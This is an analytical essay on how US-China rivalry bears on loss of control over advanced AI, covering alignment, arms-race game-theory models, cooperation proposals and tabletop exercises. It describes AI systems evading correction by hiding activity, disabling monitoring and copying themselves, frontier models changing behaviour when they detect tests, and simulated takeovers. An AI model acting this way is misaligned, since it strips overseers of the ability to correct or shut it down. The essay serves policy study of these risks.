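# How international relations bear on loss of control over advanced AI

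## Loss of control and rivalry between states

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably correct, constrain or shut down AI systems. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. It has since become a question of international relations too, because the two states with the most capable AI, the United States and China, are rivals. Many researchers and some governments think people will keep advanced AI under control only if such rivals cooperate. Others think a leading state could keep AI under control alone, or that companies and unsolved technical problems matter more than diplomacy.

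### What it means to lose control

A common starting point is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, like the models behind today's chatbots and software agents, "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would require extreme sacrifices or be impossible. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps almost the same words. The newer wording more plainly covers cases in which people could regain control, but only with extreme sacrifices. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization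 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower threshold. Under the Code, humans need only lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even temporarily.

People could lose control of AI suddenly or gradually. In a sudden loss, a system evades correction. It might hide what it is doing, disable monitoring or copy itself to machines its developers do not run, so that by the time anyone notices, it can no longer be shut down. A gradual loss can happen without any system resisting control. People hand decisions to AI systems, perhaps because their competitors do, until the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight and nobody can take them back. The 2025 edition of the safety report calls this gradual loss "passive" and uses "active" for scenarios in which systems behave in ways that undermine control.

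The two pairs of words do not quite match, since a system could also undermine control slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, expects loss of control to emerge gradually as models influence social, economic and decision-making domains. Neither description fits well when people lose control without any AI gaining it, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out can happen if AI causes enough disruption.

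In misuse, unlike loss of control, a person still controls the system. If someone gets an AI system to design a pathogen, the harm comes from the system following instructions. Goldstein draws a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, between malevolent people who use AI to make weapons and models that deceive and "go rogue" on their own. The distinction blurs when someone instructs a system to escape oversight or deliberately releases a highly agentic system (one that plans and acts with little supervision), a route to loss of control that the Singapore Consensus explicitly includes. That choice leads to loss of control if nobody, including the person who made it, can reverse it.

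Bengio's panel sets three conditions for the severe, active scenarios. A system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. A system that can rent cloud computers has much more opportunity than a customer-service chatbot. Rivalry between states most directly affects the third condition, because strategic pressure and the hope of a lasting advantage from early adoption influence where people deploy AI. It may also affect the second, if haste leaves less time to find out what a system is disposed to do.

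Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others think that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The experimental evidence does not settle the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that a system might need to escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. It assessed whether each study measured the intended property, covered that property's full scope, and produced results that would carry over to real deployment. No study did well on the last criterion, because the settings were mostly artificial. The paper graded the evidence "weakly plausible" overall, which is not an estimate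 of the probability of loss of control.

This evidence is also old by the standards of the field. Uuk and colleagues covered systems from mid-2025 or earlier. In February 2026, Bengio's panel wrote that AI agents could not yet sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require. That judgement looks less secure since several agents broke into outside organisations' systems later in 2026.

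### Why alignment is unsolved

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment would be enough to keep a system under control, as Uuk and colleagues note, but it is not necessary, because developers might contain a misaligned system with sufficient safeguards.

Nobody knows how to write human intentions into an AI system directly, so developers reward outputs they like and adjust the system towards whatever earns more reward. This can go wrong when the reward is a poor proxy for the aim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that learned from feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but were right no more often. Training can also go wrong when the reward is fine but the system learns the wrong lesson from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that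 always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In both cases the behaviour looked good in training, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. Developers can test a system before release, but tests are losing some of their value. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. Its sources include the system card (safety documentation) that OpenAI published in 2026 for its model GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere.

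This may be harder with more capable systems, since early evidence suggests that they are more likely to find and exploit mistakes in the feedback. That matters because the argument about rival states mostly concerns systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Many researchers expect it within a decade, and a few say it is already here. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

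The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. If AI systems do AI research, each generation can help build a better one, and the improvements may compound in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which would slow their economic effects. Much of the strategic argument depends on who is right, because a fast explosion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous advantage.

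### Anarchy, the security dilemma and relative gains

Scholars of international relations begin from the fact that states have no world government above them. They call this condition anarchy, though they don't mean chaos by it. Because there is no such government to enforce treaties as courts enforce contracts, a state that breaks a treaty faces only what other states are willing and able to do about it. Each state must therefore look after its own safety, and before it accepts a rival's promise about AI, it has to consider what would happen if the promise were false.

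Even cautious states can frighten each other under anarchy. In a security dilemma, one state's effort to make itself safer makes another less safe and provokes a response. Suppose the United States trains a model to find and repair flaws in its own computer networks. The same model can find flaws in Chinese networks. Beijing cannot tell which use Washington intends, so it trains a similar model. Washington then has a new reason for alarm, and both governments are less safe even though each wanted only safety.

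States probably find it harder to judge a rival's strength in AI than in older weapons. Satellites can photograph bombers and missile silos. AI is much harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues observe, and assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could examine the same systems and disagree about who is ahead.

A further obstacle concerns how states value a deal. A state that cares about absolute gains asks only whether the deal leaves it better off. A state that cares about relative gains also asks whether the deal leaves its rival better off by more. A simple formula makes the difference visible. Let *v* be a state's own gain, *w* its rival's gain, and *k* the weight it puts on the difference between them. The deal is then worth

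*v* − *k*(*w* − *v*).

In an invented example, an agreement is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, and the United States subtracts *k* times the difference from its own gain. If *k* is zero, the United States values the agreement at 4 and signs. If *k* is 2, it values the agreement at zero, and if *k* is any higher, it rejects an agreement that would have left it better off. Real gains are seldom so easy to measure. The size of *k* depends on what the rival could do with its extra gain. It should be close to zero between friendly trading partners and large between states that each suspect the other could turn a modest lead in AI into domination.

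A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and later writers have described how it might arise. A superintelligence might locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would make the adversary's nuclear deterrent largely ineffective. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

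No one can test these claims yet, because no superintelligence exists. But even without proof that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a state can fear that a rival will get one. That fear may be enough to start a race, in which each side's main aim is to reach a given level of AI before the other. Unlike earlier weapons such as missiles, AI might acquire aims of its own. Rendall and colleagues argue that the first state to reach superintelligence might replace anarchy with a hierarchy under its own rule, but that a superintelligence that escaped control might end up at the top instead.

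### Who can build frontier AI in December 2026

Only the United States and China are at or near the level of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems. In 2024 the United States produced 64.5% of the models that Epoch AI, a research organisation, classed as notable, and China produced 24.2%. Other places matter as suppliers of parts. Taiwan, for example, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status is a source of tension between the two powers.

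The United States leads in AI, but the size of its lead depends on the measure and the month. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat two leading American models in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a page. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the release undermined estimates of a six-to-12-month lead, which had reassured American policymakers.

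The newest estimate of the gap between American and Chinese public models is smaller still, at about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models that anyone can download ("open-weight" models) with the best that companies sell access to. On December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337 on an index of general capability. An American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that score 93 days earlier. By December 3, the leading American model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released its model on November 4. It grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, when it drops again.

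The three-month estimate is uncertain because Raschka could count only public models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap also varies by skill. In July, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, which are presumably the tasks a defence ministry cares about most. According to The Decoder, UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models in general lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Most 2026 estimates put the gap between three and eight months, and the trend is towards the lower end.

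A different objection is that China's speed in closing the gap depends partly on the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer split Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused three Chinese start-ups of distilling its model through more than 16 million conversations, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If much of China's progress derives from the United States, an American slowdown would slow China too, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

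Private companies build these systems. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; the Chinese ones include Moonshot and DeepSeek. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Two Loops* (2026), describes several organisations in each country competing near the frontier, so firms also race against others in their own country. In 2024 the commission recommended that the US government create a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but private companies still do the work. Goldstein concludes that only the companies can contain the risks they are creating. That seems too strong, since governments can still regulate the firms in their territory. But because development is private, "the United States" and "China" are shorthand in most arguments about an AI race, and a government that promises a rival to hold back is making a promise about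 the conduct of companies it does not run.

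## The argument that control depends on cooperation

The dependence claim is the claim that keeping advanced AI under human control depends on cooperation between rival states. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument for it runs:

1. An advanced AI system that escaped human control would harm every state, including the one that built it.
2. Keeping such a system under control takes time or resources that its developers could otherwise spend on making it more capable.
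3. A state that fears its rival will pull ahead will not pay that price alone.
4. No authority above the states can make it pay.
5. So people will keep control of advanced AI only if rival states cooperate.

### What the premises assume

The shared harm gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), similarly suggests in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a common instinct for self-preservation may lead even strategic rivals to negotiate. The argument is most convincing for superintelligence, because a weaker system that escaped might damage one country's networks and leave its rival unharmed.

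If controlling AI took no extra money or time, each state would secure its own systems for its own sake and nobody would need a treaty. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares AI with cars, which nobody can make safe without spending something on seat belts and airbags. He expects safety to take AI developers time too, because they will have to halt and redo training runs that have gone wrong.

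A government can make every company in its country bear the same safety costs, so that none loses ground by being careful. No authority can impose equal costs on the United States and China. The lack of a common authority also weakens domestic regulation. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI rules, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

The premise that no state will make the necessary sacrifices alone is the easiest to dispute. To support it, Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. But a state could fear the technology more than its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leader and a follower that each choose between racing and pausing, and describes four strategic worlds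 that can result. In one, a leader that fears catastrophe and has a high chance of winning decides to pause.

A calculation in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) shows how much turns on the value of winning. It concerns a state that could break an agreement and race. Count the outcome under the agreement as 1 and victory in the race as 1.5, and suppose that racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, an assumption roughly in line with expert surveys. The state then needs odds of about 3 to 1 on winning before breaking the agreement looks rational. That figure follows if defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, since the chance of winning, *p*, must then satisfy

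0.9 × 1.5 × *p* > 1,

which means that *p* must exceed 74%. If victory is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough, and if it is worth 10, an 11% chance is enough. The paper's own range for states that value extra territory and resources in simple proportion is 2 to 10. It prefers 1.5 or less, on the view that states care less about gains beyond what they already hold. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world might not fit that description, and could race against long odds.

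Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that safety work take longer than the leader's lead. Otherwise, the leader could use part of its lead for safety and still stay ahead. With an American lead of only months, the conclusion depends heavily on whether control would take weeks, years or decades of extra work.

### How strong the claim is

Some people who endorse the claim think cooperation is strictly necessary, others think it is necessary only if people must slow AI development, and others think it just lowers the risk. Much of the difference comes from their views on how long it will take to make AI safe.

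The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, takes the strictest view. MIRI (2026) holds that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Its draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt work towards superintelligence in every country, potentially for decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China made a deal but nobody enforced it elsewhere, it would probably fail within a couple of years, when the next developer caught up.

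The treaty has to reach so far partly because algorithms are improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a system of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, matching today's result would take a hundredth of the computation in a little over four years, and many more countries and companies could do it. To bring in states that would not join out of goodwill, the United States and China would lead a coalition that offered other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that refused to join.

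Scher and colleagues conclude that cooperation is strictly necessary because they think a halt is the only acceptable answer to misalignment. One alternative is to have AI systems do the alignment research, which might make a short pause enough. They reply that early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that developers would first have to align, or at least control, the systems doing the work. Someone who finds this reply unconvincing could agree that a halt would have to be worldwide but doubt that one is needed.

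In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI. He argues that longer-term containment "would require international agreements". Governments can start without such agreements by overseeing developers at home and making them liable for harm. Aguirre also expects governments to enforce much of the regime through the handful of companies that make specialised AI chips.

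Kokotajlo makes cooperation conditional in a similar way. He thinks that without a deal the United States could slow down by no more than a few months before China overtook it. He also thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, and more than a decade if only humans do the research. His group, the AI Futures Project, therefore recommends a scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike MIRI, which wants to stop before AI can automate AI research, the group would pause once AI roughly matches top human experts and use vast numbers of AI systems to work on alignment. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it.

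The philosopher William MacAskill asks for much less in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026 as work in progress. Under his proposal, the United States would commit in advance to pausing for one month once an expert panel judged that an intelligence explosion was starting. Other states could send delegates to a convention during that month if they verifiably paused too. MacAskill expects the United States to benefit because rivals would have less reason to steal its models, interrupt its supplies or attack it. A lead of well over a month would survive the pause. He concedes that if the lead is only a few months, as it is today, even a one-month pause might be too much to give up.

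Rendall and colleagues also argue that cooperation lowers the risk, although their last sentence, which begins "Unless the superpowers work together", sounds stricter. They recommend unilateral safety research as well, because a state that solved alignment could give the solution to others. The United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall's two co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already concluded in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, carries much lower catastrophic risk than racing. Governments have used similarly moderate language. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which GCSP quotes, describes many AI risks as "best addressed through international cooperation".

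The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is compatible with all of these positions. The statement, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". It does not mention rival states or specify who should impose the ban. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but their signatures are not evidence that they think control depends on cooperation.

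### Rivalry as a cause

Two thought experiments can separate rivalry between states from the technical problem of alignment. In the first, a single world government has no foreign rival, but several companies under it compete to build superintelligence, and nobody has solved alignment. The danger remains, because each company still gains by finishing first and any of them could build a system it cannot control.

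Kokotajlo's group has seen this kind of pressure in its tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In one game, the AI systems at several companies warned that they might be unable to align the next generation and recommended a pause. The players acting as chief executives told them to go faster because they feared that competitors would win.

A world government, unlike any of today's states, could order every company to stop. But it would have to recognise the danger in time and be willing to give the order. It could not simply license safe superintelligence because, as Scher and colleagues point out, regulators do not know how to align advanced AI either.

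Two hostile states could both solve alignment with a method so cheap and reliable that each uses it in every AI system. They might still go to war, and one might end up dominating the other. But neither would face a sudden loss of control, because its systems would do what it intended and shut down when it told them to.

This second case assumes a great deal. If the method made systems slower or weaker, a state might skip it to keep up. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an aligned system might not stay aligned, particularly if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. Hostile states could still lose control gradually by delegating too much to obedient systems.

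Rivalry between states is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a sudden loss of control. It makes an unsolved technical problem more dangerous because it leaves less time to solve it and makes it harder to stop. How much cooperation would help depends on what researchers could do with the extra time. If alignment needs a few more years of work, a deal that provides those years could determine whether people keep control. If alignment is easy, a deal adds little. If it is impossible, more research time would not help, and people could keep control only by never building such systems. That would require cooperation for as long as anyone was able to build them.

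### Risk with and without a deal

Few people have estimated how the risk changes with the level of cooperation, and the available figures are personal judgments. Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe five plans that an American president might follow:

| Plan | What the United States does | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can | Race |
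| C | Regulates, but slows down by no more than a few months | Race |
| B | Does the same, and tries to degrade Chinese AI | Race, perhaps with sabotage |
| A | Slows down for about a decade | Deal that each side can verify |
| S | Shuts development down | Deal |

Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current racing conditions. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if the two governments carry out Plan A. He and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

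The two risk figures are not quite comparable, because a total catastrophe could happen without any loss of control over AI. Selection could also explain some of the difference between them. If Washington and Beijing ever sign such a deal, their leaders will probably have taken the danger seriously already, and might have been more careful even without the deal.

The tabletop exercises provide some evidence that control depends on cooperation, but they can't settle the question. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100. In most, players began a few months before AI could automate AI research and did what they thought their characters would do. They usually raced, and ended with systems that could easily take over if misaligned. In about ten, the organisers stipulated that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average. However,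 the person playing the AI systems often decided whether those systems were aligned, so the results reflect the players' beliefs about alignment as well as the effects of a deal.

Some of the games that began with a deal still ended badly. In roughly two of them, the parties limited computation but did not make research transparent, and they made little progress on alignment for several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned systems took over. In another game, the systems were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. In three or four games, governments cooperated only after a system had escaped, and they shut down most data centres while it moved between collections of laptops.

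A government that believed Kokotajlo's estimates would have little reason to prefer a race to a deal. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% in a race and 15% under a deal, and again count catastrophe as zero. Even a state certain to beat its rival would gain by racing only if victory was worth more than 1.7 times as much as a successful deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue, without using numbers, that racing is in nobody's self-interest. But a state whose rival is already racing has a harder choice, because pausing alone would not protect it from the rival's systems.

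## How racing trades safety for speed

A state that joins a race still chooses how careful to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing involves giving up some safety for competitive advantage. This happens through ordinary decisions about schedules, budgets and publication.

Most obviously, racing leaves developers less time to study their models. Suppose a developer finishes training a model and wants to study it for three months before building the next one. If its rival is three months behind, the study would use up the whole lead. The developer might study the model for three weeks instead, and begin the next one knowing less about what went wrong in the last.

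Money, chips and researchers also move from safety to capability. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superhuman systems. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI never kept the promise. Competition is a plausible reason, but not the only possible one.

Racing leaves less time and fewer people for testing, which makes the testing weaker and a worrying result harder to act on. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, faced this problem in the Second World War. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but Teller and others still worried until after the first test explosion. *Uncertainty,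 Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the haste partly to American uncertainty about German progress. Fear of Germany can't explain all of it, because the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

Racing also encourages secrecy, which excludes outsiders who might catch mistakes. American, German and Soviet scientists at first published their major findings on nuclear fission in open journals. Once a bomb looked achievable, the Americans began to hide their results and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, went ahead without checking necessary calculations. An AI developer that hides its methods from a rival also hides them from independent researchers, so it relies more on its own testers, who have less time because of the race.

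### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this trade. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c*, with all values between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

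Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose two states have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. The follower gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it has no reason to take precautions, and without them it scores 0.6. The leader has to match that score to stay in front. This leaves it only 0.2 for safety, so it causes a disaster 80% of the time. If enmity is 0.5, the follower has something to lose from a disaster and takes some precautions. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%. In general,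 the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

When each state knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability, assuming two states, an enmity of 1 and µ set to 1. The same leader would therefore choose 0.4. If it learned that its rival's capability was 0.6, it would lower its safety level to 0.2. If it learned that its rival's capability was 0.1, it would raise its safety level to 0.7.

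Teams may not even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε then raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1 in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance when

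ε*se*/µ = ε/*n*, or *s* = µ/(*en*).

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ of 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
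| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

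Risk is lowest when no team knows how far along any team is, including itself. Whether it helps for teams to know their rivals' progress as well as their own depends on other conditions. With two teams at an enmity of 0.5, shared knowledge lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. But if enmity is 1 and µ is 3, so that differences in capability matter more, shared knowledge doubles the risk from 15% to 30%. This is because two strong teams will both cut corners on safety if they can see they are close, but will both be fairly careful if each knows only its own strength.

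The percentages are not forecasts. When µ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top, which may greatly exaggerate the benefit of carelessness. The model also assumes that every team will race.

Two later models offer reasons why anyone would race despite the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide fixed resources between speed and safety. Once there are more than a critical number of companies, each one races even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. A catastrophe would harm it whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses similar reasoning to explain why states might speed up when the standard theory of investment under extreme uncertainty implies that they should wait.

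Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find ways to make the race safer, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. If one company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. When there are few competitors, giving each of them more computing power can also reduce the risk, because they can then do safety work alongside capability work. If the same holds for states, limiting a rival's chips could make that rival less careful.

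### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Two states compete, and if *k*₁ and *k*₂ are their scores (capability minus safety, as before), the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably a better score wins. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and 98% if *m* is 20.

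More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skipping a precaution raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether states should know about each other's progress. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, shared knowledge made the race more dangerous when *m* was above about 6 and safer when it was below. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead can settle.

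The race gets worse if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing its own version of the technology. Each state's precautions then protect it less, because its rival's carelessness can still harm it, so it takes fewer. This assumption is more realistic for loss of control, since the state in second place could also build a system that escapes. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when only one side is reckless. They expect democracies to care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, but in their model a democracy still cuts safety further when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

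Two Cold War examples illustrate how information about a rival's progress can affect a race. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, apparently hoping that the United States would give up the contest. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the Americans hurried to catch up. By 1961, when they discovered the mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In space, the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and an American satellite programme that had suffered repeated delays suddenly became a priority.

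Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence for it. The missile race fits the model poorly because the United States was wrong about Soviet progress, whereas states in the model are uncertain but not deceived. The case still suggests that honest disclosure can sometimes calm a race, as the model predicts when the gap is large.

A large gap between rivals does not always reduce the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state will use a technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the follower holds back unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile, the risk rises as the gap widens, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of an earlier version of that work.

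American and Chinese AI models are only months apart, and much of the evidence for this is public. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect competitors in this position to cut the most corners on safety if a small lead could decide the race, as it might in an intelligence explosion. They expect openness to make the race safer if luck matters a great deal, or if a lead in the laboratory takes years to turn into power.

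### How risky strategies spread

The models described so far assume that each side works out its best response to the other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an evolutionary model, in which simulated players copy whatever strategy earns more. Some players always develop AI safely, some never do, and others start safely and then repeat their opponent's last move. Unsafe players go *r* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

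In a short race for a large prize, players do better as a group by being safe when *p*, the risk from unsafe development, is greater than 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. But safe strategies have the advantage only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*r*). If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, players drift into unsafe development even though all of them would gain if everyone were careful. Below 33%, speed is worth the risk to the players, and Han and colleagues think that regulation would do harm. In very long races, safe strategies do much better because the final prize matters less than the income along the way, and at low risk players may even be too cautious.

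In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same race on networks where a few players had far more connections than the rest, and unsafe development became much less common. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole population through a small minority of its members. This is more promising for an industry with many firms than for a contest between two states, which has no such minority.

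In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a similar race with 471 people recruited online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and also paid more, whatever the opponent did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units (£2), and players who tied split it.

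A player who won could still end up with nothing from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would finish with 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect slightly more under the 10% cap, about 61 units each, but only 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90%.

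Behaviour varied much less than these payoffs. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% under both the 60% and 90% caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. A separate gambling task meant to measure appetite for risk did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

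The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In their planned model, which allows for some pairs being riskier throughout, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

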